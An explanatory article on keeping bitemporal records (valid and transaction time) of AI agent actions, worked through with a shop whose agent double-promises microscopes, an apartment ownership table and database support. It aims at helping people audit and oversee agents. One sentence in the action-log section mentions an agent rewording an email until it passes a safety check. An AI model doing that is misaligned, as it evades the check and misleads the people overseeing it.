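# Bitemporal records of AI agent actions: auditing beliefs, settling double promises and undoing mistakes

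## Why a record of an agent's action needs two dates

A bitemporal record dates every fact twice, by the period when the fact held in the world and by the period when a record system carried it as the current entry. The two periods often differ because records are often updated late. In an example from TDWI's *The Bitemporal Problem*, a customer moves on the first of the month, but nobody updates the database until the fifteenth. Anyone who relies on the database to post a parcel during those two weeks sends it to the wrong house. Database researchers worked out how to keep both dates in the 1980s and 1990s. Companies in finance and other regulated industries use the method when they must prove what they knew at some past moment, and the same need now arises with AI agents.

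An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on someone's behalf. The agents discussed here use a large language model (LLM), which is trained to produce text. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes LLM agents as systems in which the model works through a problem, plans, uses tools and executes the task. A tool is outside software that the model can call, such as a stock list, a mail account or a payment service. An agent with these tools can answer a customer, quote a price and promise delivery without its owner present. The model has no direct access to the business, only to the text that the surrounding program gives it: instructions, the conversation so far, and whatever the tools return.

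### What an agent's log usually holds

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, a widely used set of naming rules for logs, divides an agent's work into "spans", each a timed entry for one operation. A span must include the kind of operation and the model's provider. It must also include the agent's name and version, the model requested and a conversation identifier where these are available. The conventions recommend recording how many tokens (units of text) went in and came out. The chat history given to the model is recorded only if a developer switches this on. Otherwise, the log can show that the agent ran on Tuesday afternoon and took in 900 tokens, but not the stock figure those tokens contained.

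Research systems tend to keep more. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that the logging systems they covered commonly retained inputs, outputs, timings and context. Fewer retained the agent's stated reasoning or the permissions under which it acted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) links such gaps to the purpose of the logs. Developers keep logs to reproduce failures, and evaluators keep them to score tasks, so a tool history may show that a message was sent but omit the user request that authorised the recipient.

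*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a stricter standard, auditability, which requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during the run and afterwards. A log of every message would meet much of this standard. It would show, for instance, that the agent read "two in stock" before it made a promise. But it could not show whether two was the right number that day or, if it was wrong, when anyone found out. Those facts belong to the stock list, which people keep changing after the agent has acted.

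### Two microscopes, three buyers

In a hypothetical case, a seller has two microscopes of the same model. On day 1 a clerk sells one in the shop but doesn't record the sale until day 4. The seller's agent, which handles online enquiries, promises a microscope to Ada on day 2 and another to Ben on day 3.

| Day | What happens | What the records show afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The clerk sells one microscope in the shop | Two in stock |
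| 2 | The agent promises one to Ada | Two in stock, one promised |
| 3 | The agent promises one to Ben | Two in stock, two promised |
| 4 | The clerk enters the sale of day 1 | One in stock since day 1, two promised |

Each promise is a commitment, an obligation the agent accepts on the seller's behalf. The two together are a double commitment, because only one microscope is left to fulfill both.

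The *valid time* of a fact is the period during which it holds in the world. "Two in stock" holds until the sale on day 1, and "one in stock" holds from then on. *Transaction time* is the period during which the record system holds a fact as its current entry. The clerk doesn't record the sale until day 4, so until then the current entry for day 3 is two in stock. People usually supply valid times, and they can get them wrong and revise them. The system sets transaction times from its own clock, and nobody can backdate them. On day 4 the clerk can enter that the sale took place on day 1, but the entry's transaction time will still start on day 4. Such an entry is a *retroactive correction*, which changes what the record shows about an earlier period. A bitemporal record keeps the old entry beside it.

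*Decision time* is the moment at which an agent chose an action, here day 2 for Ada and day 3 for Ben. (Some database writers use the phrase differently, for the date on which someone officially decided that a fact was so.)

With these dates, an auditor can run an *as-of query*. The auditor chooses a moment in the world to ask about and a recording cutoff, and the answer uses only what the system had recorded by that cutoff. In Ben's case, the auditor asks how many microscopes were free on day 3, not counting the one taken by Ada's promise. A promised microscope stays in stock until someone hands it over, so the number free is the stock minus earlier promises.

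| Entries used to answer the question about day 3 | Stock | Promised to Ada | Free for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those recorded by day 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Those recorded by day 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Both rows are correct. The upper row shows the records as they stood when the agent chose, and by those records the promise to Ben was sound. According to the best later knowledge of the shop on that same day, shown in the lower row, the seller had nothing left to promise. An auditor judging the agent's choice needs the upper row, while a seller deciding what to tell Ben needs the lower one. *post-graph-rag* (2026), which describes a document-search system for language models with both times built in, calls the answer drawn from the entries that existed at the time "the auditable one", because it "reconstructs a past answer rather than a past world".

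Whole days are precise enough for the example but too coarse for a real shop. If the agent had promised Ben a microscope in the morning and the clerk had entered the sale that afternoon, a query for "day 3" would include the sale, even though it wasn't in the records when the agent made the promise.

### The same week in an overwritten log

Suppose instead that the seller's software keeps one stock line per product and overwrites it with each change. On day 3 the books show two microscopes, one of them promised to Ada the day before, so the agent correctly calculates that it can promise the other to Ben. The clerk then corrects the stock line to one, which erases the evidence that the books had shown two. On day 5, after Ben complains, the owner opens the log and finds one microscope in stock since day 1, one promised to Ada on day 2 and one promised to Ben on day 3. The owner would naturally,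 but wrongly, conclude that the agent promised Ben a microscope when the books showed only one and Ada already had a claim to it.

A single timestamp on the stock line would only partly fix this. Three different sequences of events that week could have led to Ben's complaint. The table compares what the line would show on day 5 in each case if the software kept only the date of the sale, or only the date of the entry.

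| What took place | Line dated by the sale | Line dated by the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Late entry: sold on day 1, entered on day 4 | One since day 1 | One since day 4 |
| Later sale: sold on day 4, entered on day 4 | One since day 4 | One since day 4 |
| Prompt entry: sold on day 1, entered on day 1 | One since day 1 | One since day 1 |

With only the sale date, a late entry looks the same as a prompt one, so the sale date isn't enough to clear the agent. If the entry was prompt, the agent promised Ben a microscope when the record showed none free, and the fault lies with the agent or whoever built it. With only the entry date, a late entry looks the same as a later sale, so an auditor can't tell whether the record was wrong when the agent made its decision or the world changed afterward. If the sale came later, the record was right on day 3, the seller could have supplied both Ada and Ben,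 and the trouble began when the clerk sold a microscope that already had a buyer. An auditor needs both dates to tell all three weeks apart.

An agent's own memory, the store of facts that some agents keep between conversations, has the same problem. The tianpan.co engineering blog post *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks* describes a hypothetical agent that grants a refund because its memory lists the customer on an annual plan, although the customer had switched to a monthly one two weeks earlier. The memory software updated the entry around then. If it overwrote the old entry, nobody can tell whether the agent acted before or after the update.

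### Where the two times come from

Snodgrass and Ahn (1985), in *A Taxonomy of Time in Databases*, drew the distinction in the form that most later work follows. Earlier authors had used the terms "physical" and "logical" time, each with a slightly different meaning. Snodgrass and Ahn replaced these with transaction time and valid time, plus a third kind for dates that the database only stores, such as one printed on a letter. They then classified databases by which of the first two they support. A database with neither keeps no past states. One with transaction time alone can return to any earlier state, including its errors, but cannot record that a change took effect before it was entered. One with valid time alone keeps the best current version of history, and each correction overwrites the earlier error. These last two types correspond to the single-date columns of the microscope table.

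In their example, a university teacher named Merrie was promoted from associate to full professor with effect from 1 December 1982, but the database did not record the promotion until 15 December. A colleague, Tom, joined on 5 December. If a user asks what Merrie's rank was when Tom joined, a database with both times returns "associate" based on its records as of 10 December and "full" based on its records as of 20 December. A database with only valid time returns "full", and the user cannot find out that it would have returned "associate" before 15 December.

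*The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, including Snodgrass, 1998) then settled the vocabulary, among them the word "bitemporal" for data that carry both times. Another example, from *Unifying Temporal Data Models* (Jensen, Soo and Snodgrass), shows why keeping just a "before" and an "after" for each correction is not enough, since a correction may itself be corrected. A personnel office records that an employee, Jake, will work in the shipping department from the 10th to the 15th of the month. On the 10th the office changes this to the 5th to the 20th. On the 15th it learns that the change was a mistake and restores the original dates. The records as they stand on the 8th show that Jake did not work in shipping on the 7th. On the 12th they show that he did, and on the 16th that he did not. In the microscope shop, too, the clerk might discover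 on day 6 that the instrument sold on day 1 was a different model, and stock would go back to two.

### What an agent had on record

Several works from 2026 apply these ideas to agents. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, applies the pair of times to agent memory and notes that they can differ, since someone may record a fact before it becomes valid or correct it after it has stopped being true. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Time and Space*, use the example of a personal assistant. "Did I know about the trip before I paid for it?" is a question about when the news arrived, while whether the trip was still planned on 27 January is a question about the world, and a system with a single timestamp will confuse the two. Cheng and colleagues have specified the part of their system that would answer such questions but have not yet built it.

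Other designs keep the bitemporal terms but simplify the model. *LEDGER* (2026), a memory design for agents, defines the correct answer to a question about an earlier time as the value valid at that time, based only on what the memory had recorded when the question was asked. It then restricts itself to the case where a fact's two times coincide. Under that restriction, the clerk's sale would count as a sale on day 4, which is the wrong week in the table above. *LEDGER* also uses "as of" for the time when a fact held in the world, while Snodgrass and Ahn's query language uses it for the time of recording, so a careful query states both times.

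Much of this literature speaks of what a database "believed" or an agent "knew". *Recorded belief* is a more modest notion: what the stored facts and the material shown to an agent said at decision time. It is no claim about the model's inner state. It covers the material shown as well as the stored facts because the two can part company. Suppose the clerk had entered the sale on the morning of day 3, and the agent had answered Ben that afternoon from a stock figure it had looked up for Ada the day before. The stock list would have contained one by then, and the text in front of the model would still have contained two. An auditor who queried only the stock list would conclude that the agent had ignored a figure it never received. (Whether it should have looked again is a fair question, but a different one.)

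Keeping two dates takes extra work, and much software can do without it. TDWI considers one timeline adequate for most everyday applications. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a general handbook, recommends both timelines for agents that run continuously for weeks or months, agents that regulators require to be auditable, and agents whose decisions depend on past states of affairs. For a shop whose clerks enter sales three days late and whose agent makes promises in the meantime, the late entries alone are reason enough to keep both.

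No established standard sets out how to keep such records for an agent. The seller would first have to store facts so that corrections don't overwrite old entries, log what the agent saw and did, and resolve contradictions among the stored facts. The seller would then have to prevent double promises, decide between Ada and Ben when prevention fails, and undo anything else based on the wrong figure. Finally, the seller would have to keep the record trustworthy and lawful, so that people can rely on it when they ask who is responsible for Ben not getting the microscope.

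## Storing facts and correcting them without erasing them

A bitemporal table stores each version of a fact as a row with start and end dates for both its valid time and its transaction time. Snodgrass's *A Case Study of Temporal Data* follows one such table through a month in which a mortgage company records two purchases and a sale of the same apartment, then finds that it had some of the dates wrong. The case study demonstrates Teradata's database software, which fills in most of the dates automatically, but the steps are the same in any database.

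### Four dates and two permitted changes

Every period in the table is a half-open interval, which includes its first day and excludes its last. Ownership "from 10 to 15 January" covers the 10th through the 14th, and the next owner's row starts on the 15th. The PostgreSQL wiki explains that consecutive rows then "snap together" without special code. If periods included both their first and last days, a program would have to add or subtract a day wherever one owner followed another. Snodgrass, in *Developing Time-Oriented Database Applications in SQL*, describes "a raft of off-by-one bugs" that developers run into soon after adding an end date to a table.

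If nobody knows when a fact will stop being true, its valid time runs to "forever". If a row is still part of the current record, its transaction time runs "until closed". Teradata stores both end dates as 31 December 9999, so they look identical in the table, even though valid time is about the apartment and transaction time is about the company's records.

The software may change the table in only two ways. It may insert a row whose transaction time runs from now "until closed", or close an open row by replacing "until closed" with the current time. It never deletes a row or edits the owner or valid dates. To correct a fact, it closes the row that contains the error and inserts rows with the right values, in a single operation so that no query can run between the two steps.

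### One apartment in January 2010

Eva Nielsen buys the apartment on 10 January, and the company enters the purchase the same day. The table now has one row, with Eva as owner from 10 January onward. On 15 January Peter Olsen buys the apartment from Eva. The company closes Eva's row and inserts two new ones.

| Row | Owner | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
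| 1 | Eva | 10 Jan | forever | 10 Jan | 15 Jan |
| 2 | Eva | 10 Jan | 15 Jan | 15 Jan | until closed |
| 3 | Peter | 15 Jan | forever | 15 Jan | until closed |

Row 2 covers the same purchase and has the right end date, but row 1 is the only evidence that, before the 15th, the company had recorded Eva as the owner with no end date.

On 20 January Peter sells to someone who has a mortgage with another lender, so the apartment leaves the company's books. The company closes row 3 and inserts row 4, which ends Peter's ownership on the 20th. On the 23rd the company learns that Eva bought the apartment on 3 January, so it adds a row for the missing week. On the 26th it learns that the right date was 5 January, closes the row it has just added and inserts a shorter one. On the 28th it learns that Peter bought on the 12th, so three days of Eva's recorded ownership belong to him. It closes row 2 and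 splits its period between two new rows.

| Row | Owner | Valid from | Valid to | Recorded from | Recorded to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eva | 10 Jan | forever | 10 Jan | 15 Jan |
| 2 | Eva | 10 Jan | 15 Jan | 15 Jan | 28 Jan |
| 3 | Peter | 15 Jan | forever | 15 Jan | 20 Jan |
| 4 | Peter | 15 Jan | 20 Jan | 20 Jan | until closed |
| 5 | Eva | 3 Jan | 10 Jan | 23 Jan | 26 Jan |
| 6 | Eva | 5 Jan | 10 Jan | 26 Jan | until closed |
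| 7 | Eva | 10 Jan | 12 Jan | 28 Jan | until closed |
| 8 | Peter | 12 Jan | 15 Jan | 28 Jan | until closed |

The four open rows (4, 6, 7 and 8) give the current history: Eva from the 5th to the 12th, then Peter from the 12th to the 20th. Each owner has two rows only because of the order in which the news arrived. Jensen, Snodgrass and Soo, in *The TSQL2 Data Model*, call a table "coalesced" if it has no such fragments, and they treat two tables as equivalent if both give the same answer for every pair of valid and transaction times. A program can therefore merge the fragments when it displays them. To merge them in storage, it must follow the usual rules and close rows 6 and 7 before inserting a combined row, because the company didn't have the combined version on record before the 28th.

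### The same question at three cutoffs

In such a table, an as-of query about day *v* with recording cutoff *t* returns the rows that satisfy both of these conditions:

valid from ≤ *v* < valid to

recorded from ≤ *t* < recorded to

To find the owner on 13 January, an auditor sets *v* to the 13th and tries different cutoffs. A cutoff of 14 January returns row 1, 18 January returns row 2, and 29 January, after the last correction, returns row 8. If the auditor drops the first condition, the query returns the whole ownership history as the company had recorded it at the cutoff.

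| Record as it stood on | Ownership history on record | Owner on 13 January |
|---|---|---|
| 14 January | Eva from the 10th, no end | Eva |
| 18 January | Eva from the 10th to the 15th, Peter from the 15th, no end | Eva |
| 29 January | Eva from the 5th to the 12th, Peter from the 12th to the 20th | Peter |

An agent that wrote to Eva as the owner on 14 January contacted the wrong person, but its employer's records listed her as the owner at the time.

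The auditor can also choose one day in the world and leave the cutoff open to see how the answer for that day changed. For 13 January, the table has Eva on record from 10 to 28 January and Peter after that, so anyone who looked up that day's owner before the 28th got the wrong name. For 4 January, it has Eva on record only from the 23rd to the 26th. That error lasted three days and does not appear in the final history, but the auditor can still find it and the dates between which someone could have relied on it.

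Snodgrass's table records valid time to the day, on the assumption that an apartment won't change hands twice in one day. It records transaction time to the microsecond, and the queries likewise give each cutoff as a time of day with its time zone.

Snodgrass also offers a test for retroactive changes, which lists every row whose valid time starts before its transaction time. On the eight rows above, it returns six, although the company made only three retroactive corrections. Rows 2 and 4 restate earlier entries with a new end date, and the correction of the 28th produced two rows. An auditor who used this test to count late entries would overstate how slow the company's clerks were.

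### Current, sequenced and non-sequenced changes

The first three entries in the apartment's history are *current* changes. They take effect in the world when they are recorded, so the user gives no dates and the software fills in all four. The three corrections are *sequenced* changes, in which the user states the period affected. That period can be in the past, as it is here, or in the future, as when an office enters a promotion that starts next month. In both cases the transaction time starts when the change is recorded.

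A *non-sequenced* change treats the valid dates as ordinary columns and selects rows by their contents. Snodgrass's example is an instruction on 30 January to delete all records for Eva. The software closes rows 6 and 7, so the current history shows that Peter owned the apartment from the 12th to the 20th and nobody owned it before. Queries with earlier cutoffs still return Eva. The instruction changed the company's records although nothing had happened to the apartment, so a developer would be wise to let few people, and even fewer agents, issue such instructions.

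Sequenced changes are hard to program because the stated period can cover an existing row, cut off one end of it or fall in its middle. PostgreSQL's *Updating and Deleting Temporal Data* gives an example of the last case. A product costs 8.00 from January 2022 onwards, and a user changes the price to 12.00 from September 2023 to March 2025. One row becomes three, with the old price on either side of the new one. In a bitemporal table, the software must also close the original row to preserve the old price list. Even the simple current change of 15 January takes five instructions and 31 lines in conventional SQL, the standard database language, though Teradata's version needs only one short instruction. Snodgrass's worst case takes about 60 lines.

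### One owner at each pair of times

The company wants its record, at any moment, to show at most one owner per property for any given day. An ordinary table would enforce this with a key, a column whose value may appear only once, but all eight rows above share the same property number. Adding the valid start date to the key doesn't help. Suppose that on 28 January a clerk inserts row 8, which gives the apartment to Peter from the 12th, but forgets to close row 2, which gives it to Eva from the 10th. The start dates differ, so both rows satisfy the key, and the record shows two owners for the apartment on the 13th.

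The database therefore has to compare whole periods. If each row is drawn as a rectangle, with transaction time along one side and valid time along the other, two rectangles for the same property may touch but not overlap. The software only needs to check a new row against the open ones. Closed rows left the current record before the new row entered it, so they can't overlap with it in transaction time.

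This rule would also stop a shop from recording two stock figures for the same product on the same day. An agent could still make two promises against one figure, because each promise is a separate fact and both rows are true.

### What databases support

The 2011 edition of the SQL standard, SQL:2011, added both kinds of time, calling valid time "application time" and transaction time "system time". For application time, it provides keys that reject overlapping periods and a command that splits rows automatically when a user changes part of a period. For system time, the database sets the dates, keeps the superseded rows and answers queries about its earlier states. A table may have both, and BSI's *Guidance for the use of database language SQL* lists bitemporal tables among the language's features. Vendors have adopted the standard piecemeal. MariaDB, for example, introduced system time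 in version 10.3 and application time in version 10.4.3, while Microsoft's SQL Server introduced only system time in 2016.

PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has the other half. Version 18 added temporal constraints, including keys that reject overlapping valid periods and references between tables that must hold for a whole period, so that a product variant can't exist on a day when the product doesn't. Version 19, released on 19 November 2026, lacked FOR PORTION OF, the standard's row-splitting command, which testers had been using since the summer (PostgreSQL, 2026). PostgreSQL had announced the removal in September, in the notes to the fourth test version (PostgreSQL, 2026).

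The fault behind the withdrawal matters to anyone whose clerks and agents correct the same table. *Getting Ready for PostgreSQL 19* (2026) reproduces it with a racing driver's contract, recorded as McLaren from 2007 to 2013. One user changes the years 2007 to 2010 to Ferrari. Before that change is final, a second user asks to change 2011 to Williams, and the database makes the second user wait. When the first change goes through, the original row shrinks to 2007–2010 and a new McLaren row covers the rest. The second command rechecks the original row, which no longer includes 2011, and can't see the new row, which didn't exist when the command began. It reports zero rows updated and no error, and the Williams correction is lost.

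Programmers can avoid this by locking the affected rows with a separate query before changing them, or by using a stricter setting for simultaneous transactions. Those who split rows by hand face the same hazard and need the same lock. Peter Eisentraut, the developer who withdrew the command, did not find it "a convincing feature with that limitation". Eisentraut (2026) explains in *The reverts will continue until morale improves* that developers pulled eight to ten significant features from version 19, partly because code review with language models was turning up defects faster than people could fix them. He expects many of the features to return.

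Even with FOR PORTION OF, a PostgreSQL table would not have been bitemporal. The command shrinks the original row in place, so the earlier version disappears. The documentation prepared for PostgreSQL 19 says that the database does not support system time and points users to extensions or to triggers (code that runs automatically whenever a row changes). One extension, Periods, recreates the standard's system versioning, but the PostgreSQL wiki's *Temporal Extensions* notes very little activity on the project. A business that uses PostgreSQL can leave the overlap check to the database, but it has to set up its own way to record transaction times.

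XTDB instead puts both times on every record, so developers needn't decide in advance which tables will need them. XTDB's *Bitemporality*, part of the documentation for version 1, explains that users may write into the past or future of valid time but can't give a new entry a past transaction time. If a user gives no valid time, XTDB uses the transaction time. In the documentation's example, border checkpoints report late to an investigator, who asks which people were in the United States on day 2, according to the records as of day 3. XTDB returns persons 2, 3 and 4. It leaves out person 1, who had been in the country since day 0, because the checkpoint's report arrived only on day 4.

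### Event logs and snapshots

Some systems keep an event log instead of a table of versions. The log lists changes in the order they arrived, and a program rebuilds the state at any cutoff by replaying the entries up to that point. The apartment's log would have six entries, and the first two would be enough to answer a question as of 18 January. Each entry still needs a valid date as well as a recording date, or the log has the same weakness as a table with one timestamp. Other systems save snapshots, which are complete copies of the data made at set intervals.

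Clifford and Isakowitz (1992), in *On the Semantics of Transaction Time and Valid Time in Bitemporal Databases*, point out the waste in repeated copies: at most moments nothing in a database changes. Some arithmetic gives an idea of the scale. Suppose a lender has 10,000 properties on its books and makes 20 changes a day for a year, and each change adds between one and three rows to a bitemporal table. (The six entries for the apartment added eight rows.)

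| Design | Entries or rows after a year | Work needed for an as-of query |
|---|---|---|
| Daily snapshots | 3,650,000 | Open the copy for that day |
| Event log | 17,300 | Replay the entries up to the cutoff |
| Bitemporal table | 17,300 to 31,900 | Find the rows that pass four date comparisons |

The snapshot figure is a minimum because it assumes one row per property. A copy that held only the current owners on 29 January would list no owner for the apartment, and it couldn't show who the company then thought had owned it on the 13th. Each copy would need the full ownership history to show that. Snapshots also miss what happens between them. If the company had saved copies only on 15, 22 and 29 January, they wouldn't show that it had once dated Eva's purchase 3 January.

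An event log is compact and easy to write, but answering a query means replaying its entries. Replaying one property's entries is quick if the log is indexed by property, but answering "which properties did Peter own?" may require replaying the whole log. The answer also depends on the program that replays the entries. If developers later change how it interprets a correction, the same log can produce a different answer, so an auditor needs the old program too. Saving occasional snapshots and replaying only the entries after a snapshot reduces the work, but the answer still depends on the program.

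A log, however, can hold the reason for each change. The table shows the same pattern on 15 and 28 January, with the company closing one row and opening two, although the first change was a sale and the second was a correction. A bitemporal table needs an extra column to record the reason. An agent's employer would probably do best to use both designs, with a log for events such as messages and promises, and a bitemporal table for facts that people look up and correct.

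### Mistakes with the dates

Someone who wants the record to look right may be tempted to backdate transaction time. Suppose that on 28 January a clerk inserts Peter's corrected row with a recording date of 12 January. An as-of query for 14 January would then return both Eva, from row 1, and Peter, whom nobody at the company had heard of by then. The overlap check wouldn't catch this, because it looks only at open rows and assumes every new row starts at the time it is inserted. A database that sets transaction times itself prevents such backdating. Where triggers set them, the developer has to block direct edits to those columns, though protecting the record against deliberate tampering takes more than that.

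Backdating can also happen by accident. In PostgreSQL, the usual function for the current time, now(), returns the time the transaction began. If an import starts at 14:00 and becomes final at 14:10, its rows carry the time 14:00. An agent that consulted the table at 14:05 saw none of them, yet an auditor who later asks what was on record at 14:05 will find them all. Clifford and Isakowitz quote a definition of transaction time that allows a system to use the time a transaction becomes final, which avoids the problem. When data is moved from an older system, its transaction time in the new system starts on the day of the move, and the old system's recording dates belong in a separate column.

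Using one timestamp for both times often works at first. In the apartment's first three entries, the date in the world and the date of recording coincide, a case that Jensen and colleagues call "degenerate", so a developer who tested a single-date table on them would find nothing wrong. The single timestamp fails with the entry of 23 January, as it did with the microscope seller's late sale. If the entry is dated by its recording, for instance, the table shows Eva buying the apartment after Peter had sold it. In Snodgrass's account of how such projects go, the trouble surfaces when users complain that copies of the same year-end report contain different numbers, and the developers find that someone changed the data between printings.

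"Now" causes errors because the time it refers to keeps changing. Clifford and Isakowitz found one such error in a well-known published table. The table used Merrie, the teacher in Snodgrass and Ahn's example, but gave her lower ranks: assistant professor from September 1977 and associate professor from December 1982. To record the promotion, the table's author changed the end of the first row's valid time from open-ended to December 1982, but left its transaction time running from 1977. The same shortcut on 15 January would change the end of Eva's row from "forever" to the 15th. A query as of the 14th would then show Eva's ownership ending the next day, as if the company had known about Peter in advance.

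The stand-in value for "until closed" can mislead as well. If that value is a distant date such as 31 December 9999, a query with a cutoff next year will match every open row and return today's record as though it were next year's. The software should therefore refuse cutoffs later than the present. Clifford and Isakowitz also show that if the software instead reads the symbol for "until closed" as zero, an as-of query finds nothing.

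Clifford and Isakowitz also have doubts about recording facts as true "forever". In their example, a table lists Jane as an assistant professor without end, although university rules limit the post to seven years. The person who made the entry presumably meant "until something changes". They propose treating an open-ended row as a statement about each day only once that day arrives. Under that reading, the company's record on 14 January showed Eva as the owner that day and did not cover 1 March. The difference is small for a mortgage company, but it matters to an agent that finds two items recorded as in stock "forever" when a customer wants delivery next month.

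## Recording what an agent saw, decided and did

A bitemporal table can show what the seller's books contained on day 3, but not whether the agent read them. Only the log of the agent's actions can link the promise to Ben to the stock figure it relied on, and the software has to record that link when the agent makes the promise. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between tasks, warns that without such links an auditor can only guess which stored record led to an action.

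### The fields of an action record

The eight fields below combine elements of several 2026 designs. Those designs don't sort their fields by valid and transaction time, so the right-hand column is an inference from database practice, not an established standard.

| Field | What it holds | Times it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Material shown | The exact text and images the model received, in order | Transaction time only |
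| Facts read | The identifier and version of each stored fact, and when the agent read it | Both, through the version of the fact |
| Model and configuration | Model version, settings, tool descriptions, version of the surrounding program | Transaction time only |
| Instruction and authority | The request that led to the action and the permission that covered it | Request: transaction time only. Permission: both |
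| Decision time | The moment when the model's output with the chosen action arrived | One clock reading |
| Tool call | The tool and all its arguments | Transaction time only |
| Outside response | The full reply and when it arrived | Transaction time, plus valid time if the reply reports a fact about the world |
| Outcome | Succeeded, failed or unknown | Both |

A field needs a valid time if people may learn its contents late. The software logs the text it sends to the model as it sends it, so one date is enough. (Software that writes its log entries in batches should also store when each event happened.) Permissions, however, can change before anyone records the change. Suppose the owner tells the clerk on the morning of day 3 that the agent may no longer promise microscopes, and the clerk enters this on day 5. Between those times, the agent had no permission to promise Ben a microscope,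 but the record still showed that it did.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a program for running agents that records what the model is shown by writing a manifest for every call. The manifest lists each stored item that the program considered, whether it included the item, and why. An item may be left out because, for example, the agent lacks permission to see it or the text has reached its token limit. The manifest also shows whether the program passed the item on word for word, condensed it or cut it short. If the seller's software had dropped Ada's promise for lack of room, the agent would have seen two microscopes in stock and none promised, and the manifest would show the auditor why. For agents that work by looking at a screen, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) adds a fingerprint of the screenshot and the element the agent clicked.

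Each fact an agent reads needs its own timestamp, separate from the decision's, because the agent takes a few seconds to act. Suppose the agent looks up the stock at 10:14:02 and the model's answer arrives at 10:14:09. If the clerk enters a sale at 10:14:05, an as-of query with the decision time as its cutoff returns one microscope, although the agent had read two. Recording a reference to the exact version of the row avoids this problem. If another model chose between conflicting facts, that choice should have a separate entry.

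A log should record an agent's authority for an action as well as which agent acted. In their survey of agent logs, Wang and colleagues count permission information as present only if the log includes the permission that determined whether the action was allowed. The log should also include both the model name the program requested and the version the provider reports having used, since a provider can point the same name at a newer model.

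A tool call and its result need at least two entries. Yu (2026), in *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, proposes a reusable "action audit trail" that writes an entry before each action, another after it, and one if an error occurs. Yu says it should record tool calls "with parameters" and link them to the request that triggered them. But in the paper's sample code, the entry before an action stores only the time, session, function name and phase. A developer who copied the sample unchanged would log that the agent sent a message, but not the recipient or the content.

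Zhang explains that a program must write its first entry before it acts, because it can crash after a mail service has sent a message but before the service's confirmation arrives. If the program writes its entry only on confirmation, it leaves no record of the message. Zhang's system therefore stores the intended action, then contacts the outside service, and then classes the result as committed, failed or unknown. It never treats a timeout or missing reply as proof that nothing happened, and after a restart it doesn't blindly repeat the call. It cancels the entry only if it can establish that it never contacted the service. The log must include unknown outcomes, even though they make mistakes harder to repair.

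The log should also include actions that an agent proposed but didn't carry out. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a supervising agent that writes exactly one entry for every proposal it decides on. If it refuses, the entry includes the rule that the proposal would have broken. Without entries for refusals, an email sent on the first attempt looks the same in the log as one that the agent reworded until it passed a safety check.

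### The promise to Ben, written out

The record of the promise could look like this. "S1" and "P1" are row numbers in the shop's bitemporal table, and all clock times are on day 3.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Material shown | Standing instructions, version 12; Ben's message; two lookup results, "2 in stock" and "1 promised". Nothing omitted or shortened |
| Facts read | S1: two in stock, valid from day 0, recorded on day 0. P1: one promised to Ada, valid from day 2, recorded on day 2. Both read at 10:14:02 |
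| Model and configuration | Model name requested, version returned by the provider, settings, tool descriptions version 3, shop program version 8 |
| Instruction and authority | Ben's enquiry, received at 10:13:50. Permission to promise any item shown as free, valid from day 0, recorded on day 0. No human approval required |
| Decision time | 10:14:09 |
| Tool call | Send a message to Ben: "We have a microscope for you. You can collect it on day 6." Sent at 10:14:10 |
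| Outside response | Mail service accepted the message at 10:14:11. Delivery notice arrived at 10:20:00 and gave the delivery time as 10:14:12 |
| Outcome | Unknown, recorded from 10:14:11 to 10:20:00. Then succeeded, valid from 10:14:12, recorded from 10:20:00 |

The outcome has two versions because a mail service accepts a message before delivering it. For almost six minutes, the shop didn't know whether Ben had received its promise. The shop's software should enter the promise in the bitemporal table as soon as it sends the message, so that the agent doesn't offer the same microscope to somebody else in the meantime.

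On day 4 the clerk enters the shop sale, and the database closes row S1 and opens new ones. The action record doesn't change and still points to S1. When Ben complains on day 5, an auditor can first compare the text that the model received with the rows that were current at 10:14:02. They match, so the software passed on the right figures. If they had differed, the software would have been at fault for supplying an old figure. The auditor can then compare those rows with the best later knowledge of day 3. The stock differs, which points to the late entry. If the text had shown one microscope in stock and one already promised, the agent would have promised a microscope that its own input showed was unavailable.

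### Logged actions and recoverable actions

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish between an action that appears in a log and one that an auditor can reconstruct from the log. In their example, an agent queries a database, and the log shows the call but not the query or the data returned. They call such an action covered but not recoverable, and define a measure for each property.

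The *action coverage rate* is the share of relevant actions about which the log holds anything at all:

action coverage rate = relevant actions with at least one recorded field ÷ all relevant actions

Relevant actions include tool calls, database queries, approvals and handing tasks to other agents. Whoever runs the system decides which actions count. The auditor measures *record fidelity* only for actions that the log covers. For each one, the auditor lists the fields needed to reconstruct its effect and calculates what share of those fields the log holds. Record fidelity is the average of these shares.

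The promise to Ben involved three actions: a stock lookup, a lookup of earlier promises and a message. Suppose an auditor needs fields for each action's tool, arguments, result and time.

| What the log holds | Action coverage rate | Record fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and time for all three actions | 3/3 = 1 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| All four fields for the message, nothing on the lookups | 1/3 = 0.33 | 4/4 = 1 |
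| All four fields for all three actions, except the result of the stock lookup | 3/3 = 1 | (3/4 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.92 |

The first two rows show why Nian and colleagues want both measures, since each log gets a perfect score on one of them. The third row shows a weakness in record fidelity. The measure gives every field equal weight, so the log scores 0.92 even though it lacks the one number that the dispute with Ben depends on.

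Nian and colleagues also prove that if a rule depends on a field that no relevant log entry contains, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent kept the rule. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, but the result is useful in practice. Before the agent starts work, the seller can write down each of its rules, such as "promise only what is free", list the fields needed to check it, and compare the list with the log.

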